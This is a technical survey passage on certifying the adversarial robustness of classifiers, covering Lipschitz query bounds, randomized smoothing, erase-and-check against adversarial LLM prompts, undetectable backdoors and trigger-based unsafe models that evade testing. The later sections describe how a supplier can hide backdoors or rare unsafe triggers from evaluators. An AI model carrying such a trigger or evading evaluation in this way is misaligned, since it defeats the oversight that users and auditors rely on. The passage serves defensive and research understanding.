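If the score at $x$ has absolute value $s$, every point closer to $x$ than $s/L$ has the same label, because the score cannot cross zero within that distance. With more than two labels, $s$ is the margin between the highest score and the runner-up, and $L$ is the margin's Lipschitz constant, which is at most twice that of the individual scores.

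The certifier needs the scores as well as the Lipschitz constant $L$. For example, a classifier that labels only the point $p$ as 1 can use the score $f(z) = -\|z - p\|$, which has $L = 1$. No number of label queries can certify this classifier, but a single score query at $x$ returns $-\|x-p\|$ and certifies every radius smaller than the distance to $p$. Knowing that $L = 1$ doesn't help a certifier who sees only labels, because for any closed set, some score with $L = 1$ labels exactly that set as 1.

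### Larger regions need many score queries

If the perturbation radius $r$ is larger than $s/L$, one query at the input is not enough. Suppose every query in the region returns the correct label with the same margin $s$. Each query then rules out adversarial points within distance $s/L$. If some point of the region is farther than that from every query, the score could dip below zero there without ever changing faster than $L$ allows. The balls of radius $s/L$ around the queries must therefore cover the region, and comparing volumes shows that this takes at least

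$$\left(\frac{Lr}{s}\right)^d$$

queries in $d$ dimensions. When the margin is enough to certify half the radius, this is about a million queries in 20 dimensions and about $10^{236}$ in 784. Adaptive queries don't help here either.

Real scores vary across the region, and a certifier can save queries where the margin is wide. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021) worked out how many queries this saves in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*. They study algorithms that look for the maximum of an unknown function with a known Lipschitz constant $L$. The algorithms must also give an error certificate, which is a guaranteed limit on how far the value at the best point found can be below the true maximum. For robustness, the function is the highest wrong score minus the correct one, and the input is robust exactly when the maximum over the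 region is negative.

Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the region into cells and query the centre of each.
2. Add to each value the most that the function could rise within the cell, which gives an upper bound for the cell.
3. Split the cell with the highest upper bound and query the centres of its parts.
4. Repeat until the highest upper bound is within $\epsilon$ of the best value found.

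Under a mild condition on the shape of the region $\mathcal{X}$, the number of queries is at most of order

$$\int_{\mathcal{X}} \frac{dx}{(\max f - f(x) + \epsilon)^d}.$$

Every certified algorithm needs at least this order of queries, up to a logarithmic factor and a factor that depends on how far $L$ exceeds the function's true constant. This result settled a question open since 1991 for more than one dimension. The upper and lower bounds match in how they depend on the function and on $\epsilon$, but the upper bound's constant includes a factor of $128^d$, so they don't give usable query counts in high dimensions.

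On the interval from 0 to 1 with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the integral is 100 for a constant function and only 4.6 for a function that falls from its maximum at a rate of 1. Constant functions are the hardest to certify. Finding the maximum takes one query, because every point is a maximum, but certifying it takes about $(L/\epsilon)^d$ queries, because a narrow bump could be anywhere. The lower bound holds even for an algorithm designed for one particular function, because its certificate must stay valid if the actual function is different.

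The bound no longer holds if $L$ is exactly the function's true constant. Bachoc and colleagues show that two queries are enough for $f(z) = L\|z\|$ on the unit ball in two or more dimensions. The first, at the centre, returns 0, so no value in the ball can exceed $L$. The second, on the edge, returns $L$, which must be the maximum. They consider this case unrealistic because nobody is likely to know the exact constant of an unknown function.

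### An estimated constant is not a certificate

Even a useful upper bound on $L$ is hard to obtain for a large neural network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that bounds on the constant over all inputs tend to be very loose for expressive networks, and that computing the constant near one input is intractable in general.

The CLEVER score, which Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses gradients to estimate a robustness radius. It measures how steep the network is at random points around an input, then uses extreme-value statistics to estimate the steepest slope nearby. The radius is the margin divided by this slope. Later that year, Goodfellow gave a counterexample in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). If each input coordinate is first rounded to one of 255 levels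 per unit, a network that is easy to attack remains about as easy to attack, but its output becomes a staircase that is flat almost everywhere. The sampled slopes are then all zero, so CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust.

CLEVER is intended only for Lipschitz functions, and a staircase with jumps is not Lipschitz. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz. If the ramps take up a trillionth of each step and the input has 784 pixels, the Lipschitz constant is about a trillion times that of the original network, but the chance that a million random points include one with a nonzero slope is less than 0.1%.

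*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the score uses the network's raw outputs before the final squashing function, which avoids one common source of vanishing gradients, and that many random points will probably include some outside any misleading flat area. It accepts that layers without a usable gradient, such as rounding, remain a concern. The reply makes CLEVER more credible for networks that weren't designed to fool it, but a certificate must also hold for networks that were. Any finite set of sampled values or slopes also fits a function with a narrow spike between the samples. The lower bound of Bachoc and colleagues is consistent with this limitation, and they suggest that no certified algorithm can adapt to an unknown $L$.

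### Building in a known constant with noise

Randomized smoothing avoids the need to estimate $L$ by replacing the classifier with one whose constant is known. The new classifier $g$ adds random noise to the input many times, asks the original classifier $f$ for a label each time, and returns the label with the most votes. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate,

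$$g(x) = \text{the label } c \text{ that maximizes } \Pr\left(f(x + \varepsilon) = c\right), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p$ be the probability of the winning label $A$ at $x$, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$. Cohen and colleagues prove that $g$ returns $A$ everywhere within $\ell_2$ distance

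$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of $x$, provided that $p$ is above 1/2. If $A$ wins 90% of the votes and $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified radius is about 0.64.

This is another case of the rule $s/L$. If $p(x)$ is the vote share of label $A$ at $x$, the score $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ has Lipschitz constant $1/\sigma$ for every classifier $f$, and $A$ remains the majority label as long as this score stays positive. The certifier can estimate $p$ from labels, so it needs no access to the internals of $f$.

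To see where the radius comes from, imagine that an attacker moves the input by $\delta$. Among all classifiers that give label $A$ to a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $x$, the worst is the one that gives $A$ to the fewest noisy copies of $x + \delta$. By a standard result on hypothesis tests, this is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$. Moving the input towards that boundary by $\|\delta\|$ brings it $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ standard deviations closer, so the share falls to

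$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is above 1/2 as long as $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. For two labels, the half-space also shows that nobody can certify a larger radius from $p$ alone.

The theorem requires no assumptions about $f$. If the software around the classifier clips pixel values to the valid range, the clipping counts as part of $f$. The theorem also covers a classifier that returns 1 only at a single point $p$. Noise lands on $p$ with probability zero, so the smoothed classifier returns 0 everywhere, and smoothing removes the adversarial point without having to find it. Random sampling alone could establish only what fraction of a region is bad, but a fraction of this kind determines the smoothed classifier's label.

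If $f$ is a half-space, the smoothed classifier is identical to $f$ and $R$ is the exact distance to the boundary, so noise certifies the original classifier. With $\sigma = r$ and a tolerance of 10%, the correct label wins 84.1% of the votes if the boundary is at distance $r$ and 86.4% if it is at $1.1r$. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,000 votes per input are enough to distinguish these cases with an error rate of 0.1%, in any number of dimensions. (This is a new calculation.) The binary searches described earlier need fewer queries in 784 dimensions, but up to 33,793 in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a 32-by-32 colour image. The votes also depend on distant queries, since the noisy copies of such an image lie about $55r$ from the original.

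### How the number of votes limits the radius

Cohen and colleagues can't compute $p$ exactly, so they estimate it. They first take 100 votes to guess the winning label, then take 100,000 new votes to calculate a lower confidence bound $\underline{p}$, which is below the true share with probability at least 99.9%. If $\underline{p}$ is above 1/2, they certify the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. Otherwise they abstain.

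Even a unanimous vote doesn't show that $p = 1$. If $n$ votes all agree and the permitted failure probability is $\alpha$, the bound is $\underline{p} = \alpha^{1/n}$. For $\alpha = 0.001$ this gives the following limits:

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on $p$ | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | $1.50\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | $2.46\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | $3.20\sigma$ |
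| 100,000 | 0.999931 | $3.81\sigma$ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | $4.35\sigma$ |

Increasing the number of samples from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the largest radius that can be certified by about 55%. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ takes about 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000, and about 24 million for $5\sigma$.

Adding more noise can increase the certified radius, but it also makes the images harder to recognize. Cohen and colleagues tested this on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the smoothed classifier got 67% of the images right and had a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49%. With $\sigma = 1$, it got 44% right and had a certified radius of at least 3 on 12%. A radius of 1 covers changing one pixel value from black to white, or changing 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels each out of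 255.

The first result means that the smoothed classifier's robust loss at radius 0.5 is at most about 51%, subject to the sampling error of 500 images. The true loss may be lower, because an input without a certificate counts as a loss even if it has no adversarial point. Ashtiani and colleagues' definition of certification requires an estimate that is accurate in both directions, which smoothing does not provide in general.

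### Reducing the number of samples

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. Certifying the 738 inputs that give a margin of 5 percentage points would take 74 million queries and, at that speed, almost 23 hours. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

Accepting a smaller radius reduces the number of samples needed. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, find that using 10 to 100 times fewer samples commonly reduces the radius by only about 20%, at the same confidence. They approximate the lower bound as $p - z_\alpha\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true share of votes for the winning class, $n$ is the number of samples, and $z_\alpha$ is about 3.09 for a failure probability of 0.001. If $p$ is 90%,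 1,000 samples certify a radius of about $1.13\sigma$, which is 11% less than 100,000 samples would. The radius shrinks most for inputs on which the vote is almost unanimous.

A certifier often needs to know only whether an input is robust at one given radius $r$, which means deciding whether $p$ is above $\Phi(r/\sigma)$. For most inputs the answer becomes clear early. For example, 1,000 samples are enough to distinguish a true share of 50% from one of 40% with an error rate of about two in a billion. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow early stopping, so *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability, however long the sampling goes on. Voráček builds them in two ways, one of which uses bets like those in the audits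 of Zhou and colleagues. On small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, the betting version needed an average of 531 samples for radius 0.5, 2,169 for radius 1.25 and 2,130 for radius 2. That is 46 to 188 times fewer than the usual 100,000, with no weaker guarantee. An earlier adaptive method needed between 1,976 and 4,623.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, go further by weakening the guarantee. Their proxy certificate checks one noisy copy of an input and approves the input if, for example, the classifier's top score on that copy is above a cut-off. They set the cut-off using unlabelled inputs from the same source as the future ones, so that on average at most a share $\alpha$ of future inputs are both approved and mislabelled because of an attack. Randomized smoothing with 2,000 samples per image certified 70.1% of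 ImageNet images at radius 0.14. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the proxy approved 56.1% using 51 samples per image, 50 of them to choose the label. Running the full certificate on the images the proxy rejected raised the share to 72.4%, using an average of 829 samples per image.

The 5% is an average over inputs, calibration sets and noise, so it is not a guarantee for any particular image or type of image. This matters more to a user who has to trust one prediction than to a certifier, whose goal is an average over inputs. *RRISE* also relies on calibration. It trains a second network to predict the vote shares and converts the predictions into radii that are correct with high probability.

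*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation from the network's weights and gradients. This makes certification up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, but a certifier with only label queries can't use this method. The calculation treats the network as approximately linear around the input. The votes come from a distribution based on this approximation rather than from the network itself, so the confidence interval doesn't account for errors in the approximation. The paper gives a theoretical justification for the certificate, but it is less general than a theorem that assumes nothing about $f$.

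### What a smoothing certificate leaves out

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, as *Position* (2025) points out, and need not hold for the original. Suppose $f$ should return 0 but returns 1 on tiny discs, scattered densely and evenly, that cover 1% of the area. Almost every input then has an adversarial point very close by, so the robust loss of $f$ is close to 1. The smoothed classifier still gets 99% of its votes right and has a certified radius of $2.33\sigma$. A certifier who has to report on $f$ itself can't use this result, but a user can rely on the smoothed classifier instead of $f$, and running it takes only label queries.

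The wrapped version is slower because every prediction requires a vote. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, a prediction from 100 samples took Cohen and colleagues only 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images at a failure probability of 0.001. With 1,000 samples it abstained on 4%, and with 10,000 on 1%. An attacker can also cause abstentions, because a perturbation within the certified radius can't change the winning label but can make the vote so close that identifying the winner would take an impractical number of samples. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

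Smoothing also works poorly on a classifier trained without noise. Lin and colleagues show that networks trained only on clean images have much lower certified accuracy than networks trained on noisy ones. The theorem applies to any black box, but a large certified radius usually requires the supplier to train the classifier on noisy inputs.

An $\ell_2$ certificate also gives little protection against an attacker who may change every pixel slightly. Changing each value by up to $t$ can move an image by an $\ell_2$ distance of $t\sqrt{d}$, so an $\ell_2$ radius of $R$ certifies only an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $R/\sqrt{d}$. A 224-by-224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so $R = 0.5$ allows a change of about a third of one grey level per value. For normally distributed noise, Cohen and colleagues prove that every perturbation longer than $R$ changes the prediction of some classifier with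 the same vote shares, so no larger $\ell_\infty$ radius can be certified from the vote shares alone.

Their partial answer is that sharper images tolerate more noise. If a photograph has four times as many pixels in each direction, averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so $\sigma$ can be four times as large. The $\ell_2$ radius and $\sqrt{d}$ also grow by a factor of four, so the $\ell_\infty$ radius stays the same.

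A certifier can also use more information than one vote share. Suppose label $A$ wins 90% of the votes at noise level $\sigma$. The worst case is a half-space whose boundary is $1.28\sigma$ away, and at noise level $\sigma/2$ this half-space would give $A$ 99.5% of the votes. If a second vote at $\sigma/2$ gives $A$ 99.99%, the classifier can't be that half-space, and the certified radius can be larger. This requires a second round of sampling and a harder calculation, since the worst case must now fit both votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead combines the vote with a known Lipschitz constant for the original classifier.

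### Correcting a classifier one query at a time

Smoothing can change labels that didn't need changing. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) uses a more cautious version called a local corrector. To label a point $x$, the corrector queries the original classifier $g$ near $x$ and returns the label that a nearby robust function $h$ assigns to $x$, without having to write down $h$ as a whole.

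For two labels and a perturbation radius $r$, the corrector works as follows:

1. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $10r$ to $x$ many times, and estimate the share of noisy copies to which $g$ gives a different label from $x$.
2. If the share is above 80%, return the opposite of $g(x)$.
3. Otherwise, return $g(x)$.

If the estimated share of noisy copies of $x$ that disagree with $g(x)$ is at most 10%, then $h$ gives the same label to every point within distance $r$ of $x$. Suppose the estimates are accurate to within one percentage point, so the true share is at most 11%. The noise is wide enough that moving from $x$ to a point $x'$ within distance $r$ changes the probability of any event by at most 5 points, so at most 16% of the noisy copies of $x'$ disagree with $g(x)$. If $g(x') = g(x)$, that share is far below the corrector's 80% threshold, and the corrector keeps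 the label. If $g(x') \ne g(x)$, at least 84% of the copies disagree with $g(x')$, so the corrector flips it. In both cases $h(x') = h(x)$.

The overall robustness of $h$ depends on the noise sensitivity of $g$, which is the probability that noise changes the label of a random input. If the estimated noise sensitivity is 1%, at most 10% of inputs can have an estimated share above 10%. The margin area of $h$ then has probability at most 10%, even if almost every input was in the margin area of $g$. The corrector changes the label only for isolated inputs, those whose estimated share is above 80%, so the extra error is at most the probability of an isolated input. An input with an estimated share between 10% and 80% keeps its label but gets no guarantee.

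The number of queries depends on what kind of failure is acceptable. If each answer may fail independently with probability $\delta$, the corrector needs on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ queries for estimates accurate to within $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, Hoeffding's inequality gives 38,005 queries, for any classifier and any dimension. If the corrector flipped labels at 50% instead of 80%, as in an ordinary majority vote, it could tolerate an error of 17 points, and 132 queries would be enough (again a new calculation). But a majority vote would overrule the original classifier more often.

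With independent failures, $h$ is not quite a fixed function, since the same input can get different answers when queried again, and an attacker who keeps trying will sometimes succeed. Lange and Vasilyan need a fixed function because their corrector is the last step of a learning algorithm that has to output a robust classifier. They choose the noise once, with a single random seed, and reuse it for every input, so the estimates must be accurate at all points of the space simultaneously. No finite sample of noise can ensure this for an arbitrary classifier, because the classifier could behave differently at exactly the sampled offsets from some input than at the other points around it.

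They solve this by assuming that $g$ is a polynomial threshold function of degree $k$, which returns a label according to the sign of a polynomial. The VC dimension of this class is of order $d^k$ for a fixed degree, and the number of queries rises to

$$d^{O(k)}\,\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

In 784 dimensions, a polynomial of degree 2 has 308,505 coefficients, so with $\epsilon = 0.01$ each answer would take billions of queries. A service that can draw new noise for every request doesn't need that many. Zargarbashi and colleagues make this assumption explicit by letting their attacker know everything about the model except the noise that the service will draw.

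### Erasing text that an attacker may have added

Noise is less natural for text, but a defender can again replace the classifier with one that is easier to certify. Attackers can get some language models to answer harmful requests by adding a string of apparently meaningless words. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense called erase-and-check. It applies a safety filter, which labels prompts as harmful or safe, to the original prompt and to versions with some of the tokens erased. Tokens are the words or word fragments that the model reads. If the filter labels any version harmful, erase-and-check labels the original prompt harmful.

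If the attacker added at most $t$ tokens and erase-and-check tries every way of erasing up to $t$, one of the versions it checks is the original request. So whenever the filter flags the original, erase-and-check flags every attacked version too. This guarantee requires no smoothness. It works because the attacker can only add text, and there are far fewer ways to remove tokens than to add them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker can choose from about $10^{90}$ endings of 20 tokens, but the defender has only 20 possible endings to erase. Zargarbashi and colleagues generalize this idea with the inverse ball, the set of all inputs from which the received one could have come. They suggest their proxy certificates as an option for language models that needs less computation, but their method is a form of smoothing rather than an extension of erase-and-check.

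The number of filter calls depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. For a received prompt of $n$ tokens, it grows like $t$ for an added ending, like $(nt)^k$ for $k$ separate blocks, and like $n^t$ for tokens scattered anywhere. For a prompt of 100 tokens the counts are as follows:

| Attack | Most tokens added | Filter calls |
|---|---|---|
| Added at the end | 20 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | 20 | 1,811 |
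| Scattered anywhere | 3 | 166,751 |
| Scattered anywhere | 20 | More than $5 \times 10^{20}$ |

Certifying the procedure takes much less computation than running it. The share of unmodified harmful prompts that the filter flags is a lower bound on the share that erase-and-check flags under attack. A certifier therefore only needs to measure the filter's error rate on unmodified harmful prompts, which takes one filter call for each of 738 prompts if a margin of 5 percentage points is enough. Kumar and colleagues found that a filter based on the language model Llama 2 flagged 92% of a standard set of harmful prompts, and a small classifier that they trained for the purpose flagged 100%. For comparison, they cite an attack with 20 added tokens that reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts to 16%.

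Each additional version that erase-and-check tests is another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. With endings of up to 20 tokens, it still labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with the trained filter. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the versions. This detected over 90% of the prompts from one automated attack, but it provides no certificate, because the original request is often not among the versions checked.

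The guarantee does not cover attackers who rewrite the request instead of adding to it, or requests that the filter already misses in their original form. Allowing replaced tokens too would remove the advantage, because the defender would have to consider every token that could have stood in each position.

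## What if the supplier is not trusted?

The impossibility results for label queries rely on extreme classifiers, such as one with a single bad point in a huge region. Ordinary training would rarely produce such a classifier, but a dishonest supplier could deliberately build something similar and would then know how to find the bad points.

### Classifiers that pass every efficient test

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back, but it is much harder to check whether the company knows how to get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount. The paper calls such a hidden weakness a backdoor.

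*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* shows that every training method has a tampered version whose classifiers have an adversarial point near every input, yet no efficient tester with query access can tell them from the honest method's classifiers. Someone with a secret key can find these adversarial points quickly. If the honest classifiers have no adversarial points, nobody without the key can efficiently find one in the tampered classifiers.

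A tester is efficient if its running time, and therefore its number of queries, grows at most polynomially with a security parameter $n$. It may choose its queries adaptively and at random. An efficient tester's probability of raising an alarm differs between the two kinds of classifier by an amount that shrinks faster than $1/n^k$ for every $k$.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can reverse except with negligible probability. Nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, but digital signatures and most other modern cryptography depend on them.

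Suppose the honest method returns a classifier with robust loss 0. The tampered version has robust loss 1. A certifier that is accurate to within 0.4 with 95% confidence would report a loss below 1/2 at least 95% of the time for the honest classifier and at most 5% of the time for the tampered one. That would distinguish them, so no efficient certifier can be this accurate on both.

The exhaustive-query bound needs no assumption and rules out certifying arbitrary classifiers on large regions. But anyone who could read a single-point classifier's program would see where the bad point is. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a classifier can be tampered with so that even someone who reads its program cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original, although the program may look suspicious.

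Knowing the classifier's class no longer helps either if that information comes only from the supplier. Binary search can certify a half-space in 784 dimensions with 7,841 queries, but the supplier may have delivered something that only resembles a half-space. The theorem covers training methods that return half-spaces, so the tampered version almost always passes any efficient test that a genuine half-space passes.

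Failed attacks are equally uninformative. If the honest method is robust, every efficient attack by an outsider fails on the tampered classifier, even though that classifier's robust loss is 1. Most attackers can't find the adversarial points, but the supplier and its customers can.

The theorem is asymptotic, so it gives no minimum number of queries for a particular classifier. It also can't apply to regions small enough to search completely. For a 100-bit input with up to three flipped bits, 166,751 queries are enough to determine whether the classifier is robust, whoever built it.

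Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that users must assume the risk of a backdoor whenever an untrusted party trained the classifier. Backdoors may still be rare. If the bank thinks there is a 1% chance that the company tampered with the classifier, it should still think so after the classifier passes any efficient test that an untampered one would also pass. The bank has to base its estimate on what it knows about the company.

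A user can sometimes remove the danger without first detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a form of randomized smoothing for models that return a score between $-1$ and 1. The user averages the model's scores on noisy copies of an input, which guarantees that small changes to the input have little effect on the result, even if the supplier designed the model maliciously. Each prediction takes a constant number of queries. The averaged model's accuracy depends on how smoothly the correct answers vary, and the user can measure it on labelled data. The guarantee covers only changes much smaller than the noise. A supplier who knows the noise level can design the model to be vulnerable to larger changes, and adding enough noise to prevent this may make the model useless.

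### Failures that tests rarely trigger

A model can also pass its tests because the tests don't resemble its later use. Srivastava considers a model that behaves unsafely only on certain inputs, called triggers. Triggers have probability at most $\epsilon$ in the evaluation data and at least $\delta$ in use, where $\delta$ may be much larger than $\epsilon$. On all other inputs, the model gives the same outputs as a safe model. The evaluator wants to estimate the average loss in use. $L$ is the difference between the average loss on triggers and the average loss on other inputs.

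Even a supplier with no malice can test a classifier on data that doesn't match the customer's conditions. In one of Srivastava's examples, a company tests a self-driving car on data with little snow, and a customer in a snowy region drives it in snow almost every day.

A passive evaluator draws $m$ random inputs from the evaluation data. Srivastava proves that, for either the safe model or the unsafe one, the expected error of the evaluator's estimate is at least

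$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\epsilon)^m.$$

The evaluator sees no trigger with probability about $(1-\epsilon)^m$, in which case it has the same evidence for both models. The models' losses differ by at least $\delta L$, so any single estimate is wrong by at least $\delta L/2$ on average across the two models. This argument gives a bound twice as large as the published one.

Suppose snow appears in one test scene in 10,000 but in half of the customer's driving. Suppose also that the car always fails in snow and never fails otherwise. After 1,000 test scenes, the published bound on the expected error is 11 percentage points, and the larger bound is 23.

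An adaptive evaluator may submit any input and choose it in the light of earlier answers. The bound is then only

$$\frac{\epsilon L}{4}(1-m\epsilon),$$

which is about 0.002 percentage points for the same numbers. This is too small to matter in practice. In the proof, the triggers are scattered at random, so that every input has probability $\epsilon$ of being one, whoever submits it. They are therefore as rare in use as in testing, on average, and there is little risk to miss.

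Srivastava uses cryptography to show that an adaptive evaluator can miss a large risk. The theorem assumes that trapdoor one-way functions exist, which only someone with secret information can feasibly reverse. Users with the secret can then trigger the unsafe behaviour every time, while an efficient evaluator has almost no chance of noticing it. Srivastava acknowledges that the result also requires the evaluator to be unable to compute the function the model uses to recognize triggers.

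A supplier doesn't need cryptography to hide triggers from an evaluator if the inputs in use can depend on where the triggers are, as they do when an attacker chooses the inputs. (This argument is new to this report.) Suppose a random 1 in 10,000 inputs are triggers and the attacker submits only triggers. An evaluator with 1,000 adaptive queries has at most a 10% chance of finding one. If it finds none, it can't tell a model that always fails in use from one that never does. Its estimate of the failure rate in use therefore has an expected error of at least 45 percentage points for at least one of the two models.

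The earlier rule for clean samples also applies to finding triggers. A passive evaluator who runs $\ln(1/\eta)/\epsilon$ random tests sees at least one trigger with probability at least $1-\eta$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$, it takes 1,000 tests on average to see the first trigger, and 2,996 tests to see one with 95% probability. Srivastava's theorem states that $\ln(1/\eta)/\epsilon$ tests are required, but the proof only shows that they are sufficient. The exact minimum in this example is 2,995, so the difference hardly matters when triggers are rare.

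Critics could reject several of the assumptions. The bounds concern models constructed to be as difficult as possible to evaluate, and Srivastava says they don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. They also require the unsafe model to be indistinguishable from a safe one on every input that isn't a trigger, whereas a real unsafe model might behave differently on other inputs too. Srivastava offers an extension to partial leakage, but its formula for adaptive evaluators gives zero in the one case where it should reproduce the original theorem. Finally, the passive bound assumes that testers can't guess the triggers, but a company that thinks of snow can test the car in snow.

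### Reading the weights

An auditor who has the network's weights can calculate any output without queries, so the query bounds no longer apply. Computation is still a difficulty. Most results concern ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that verifying the robustness of such networks is NP-complete. Verifiers that always reach an answer take exponential time in the worst case. Faster ones analyze a simpler approximation of the network, so they may fail to confirm that a robust network is robust.

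Very small networks can be hard to verify. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) considers networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four units in each layer. Deciding whether such a network's output stays at or above 1/2 for every input is coNP-complete, so no efficient method can always do it unless P = NP. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) considers networks of the same width that run repeatedly on their own output. Even approximating their worst output to within a fixed error below 1/4 is NP-hard when the number of steps is limited, and undecidable when it isn't.

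*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that exact verification remains hard under random noise, which suggests that these examples don't depend on exact weights that would never occur in practice. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), the noise in this result affects every weight and bias independently.

A proof of robustness is valid even if the supplier is dishonest, and a verifier can succeed on many actual networks even though the problem is hard in the worst case. But some honest networks may be impossible to certify because they can't be told apart from dishonest ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for two types of network with one hidden layer, a supplier can tamper in a way that no efficient inspector can detect, even with all the weights and the training data. These results need stronger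 assumptions than the existence of one-way functions. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) show that for some deep networks, even an inspector with unlimited computing power would have only a small chance of telling tampered weights from honest ones. However, their backdoor makes distant inputs produce nearly identical outputs, rather than making close inputs produce different ones.

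An efficient verifier that never certifies a vulnerable input must reject all inputs to the tampered networks of Goldwasser and colleagues. Since it can't tell these networks from the honest ones, it must also reject almost all inputs to the honest networks, even if they are robust. No efficient verifier can avoid this problem, but a different way of training might.

Srivastava examines a less ambitious use of internal access. The auditor has a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal state and guesses whether the current input is a trigger. If $\gamma$ is the sum of the probe's accuracy on triggers and on other inputs, minus 1, the theorem says that

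$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2\epsilon_R^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from actual use, and as many from evaluation data, are enough to estimate the average loss in use to within $\epsilon_R$. For a probe that is 90% accurate on both kinds of input, a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, this is 61,658 of each.

However, the proof seems to have a gap, because it estimates the loss on triggers as if every evaluation sample contributed to that estimate. If triggers make up one input in 10,000, only about six of the 61,658 samples are triggers, too few for a margin of 5 points. The auditor must also know how accurate the probe is on triggers, which requires examples that a dishonest supplier would not provide.

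Suppliers may also refuse to reveal their model's weights. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes PANDA, a system that lets them prove robustness around a given input without revealing the weights. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. PANDA proves bounds calculated by CROWN, one of the fast verifiers, so it can certify only the inputs on which CROWN succeeds.

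A customer must also know that the certified network is the one in use. *NanoZK* (2026) considers a provider who may secretly replace or compress a model, or invent its outputs. In its scheme, the provider publishes a short code, called a commitment, that can't later be matched to different weights. The provider then proves that each answer comes from the committed model. A certifier who relies on queries needs similar protection, since the supplier could replace the classifier after the last query.

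A supplier can also prove that it trained the network correctly on a committed dataset, but *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes suppliers who forge the dataset. Goldwasser and colleagues show that such proofs must also cover the random numbers used in training, because correct training on honest data doesn't rule out a backdoor.

### A classifier in a checkable format

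Lange and Vasilyan's learning algorithm produces classifiers in a fixed format, and every classifier in this format can be checked efficiently for robustness. The supplier can train the classifier however it likes, as long as it delivers it in this format. This avoids the need to recognize a backdoor in an arbitrary network.

The classifier divides the space into four parallel slabs. In each slab it applies a polynomial threshold function, followed by the local corrector described earlier, which flips labels that disagree with most of their surroundings. The supplier delivers the classifier together with the numbers that define it: the coefficients of the polynomial, four thresholds, the direction of the slabs and the three boundaries between them. To check an input $x$ for perturbations up to distance $r$, the user does the following:

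1. Rebuild the classifier from these numbers and reject if it differs from the one delivered.
2. Find the slab that contains $x$, and estimate how often random noise changes the label that the uncorrected function in that slab gives to $x$. Reject if the estimate is above $0.1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the accuracy of the estimate.
3. Reject if $x$ lies within $r$ of a boundary between slabs.
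4. Otherwise accept.

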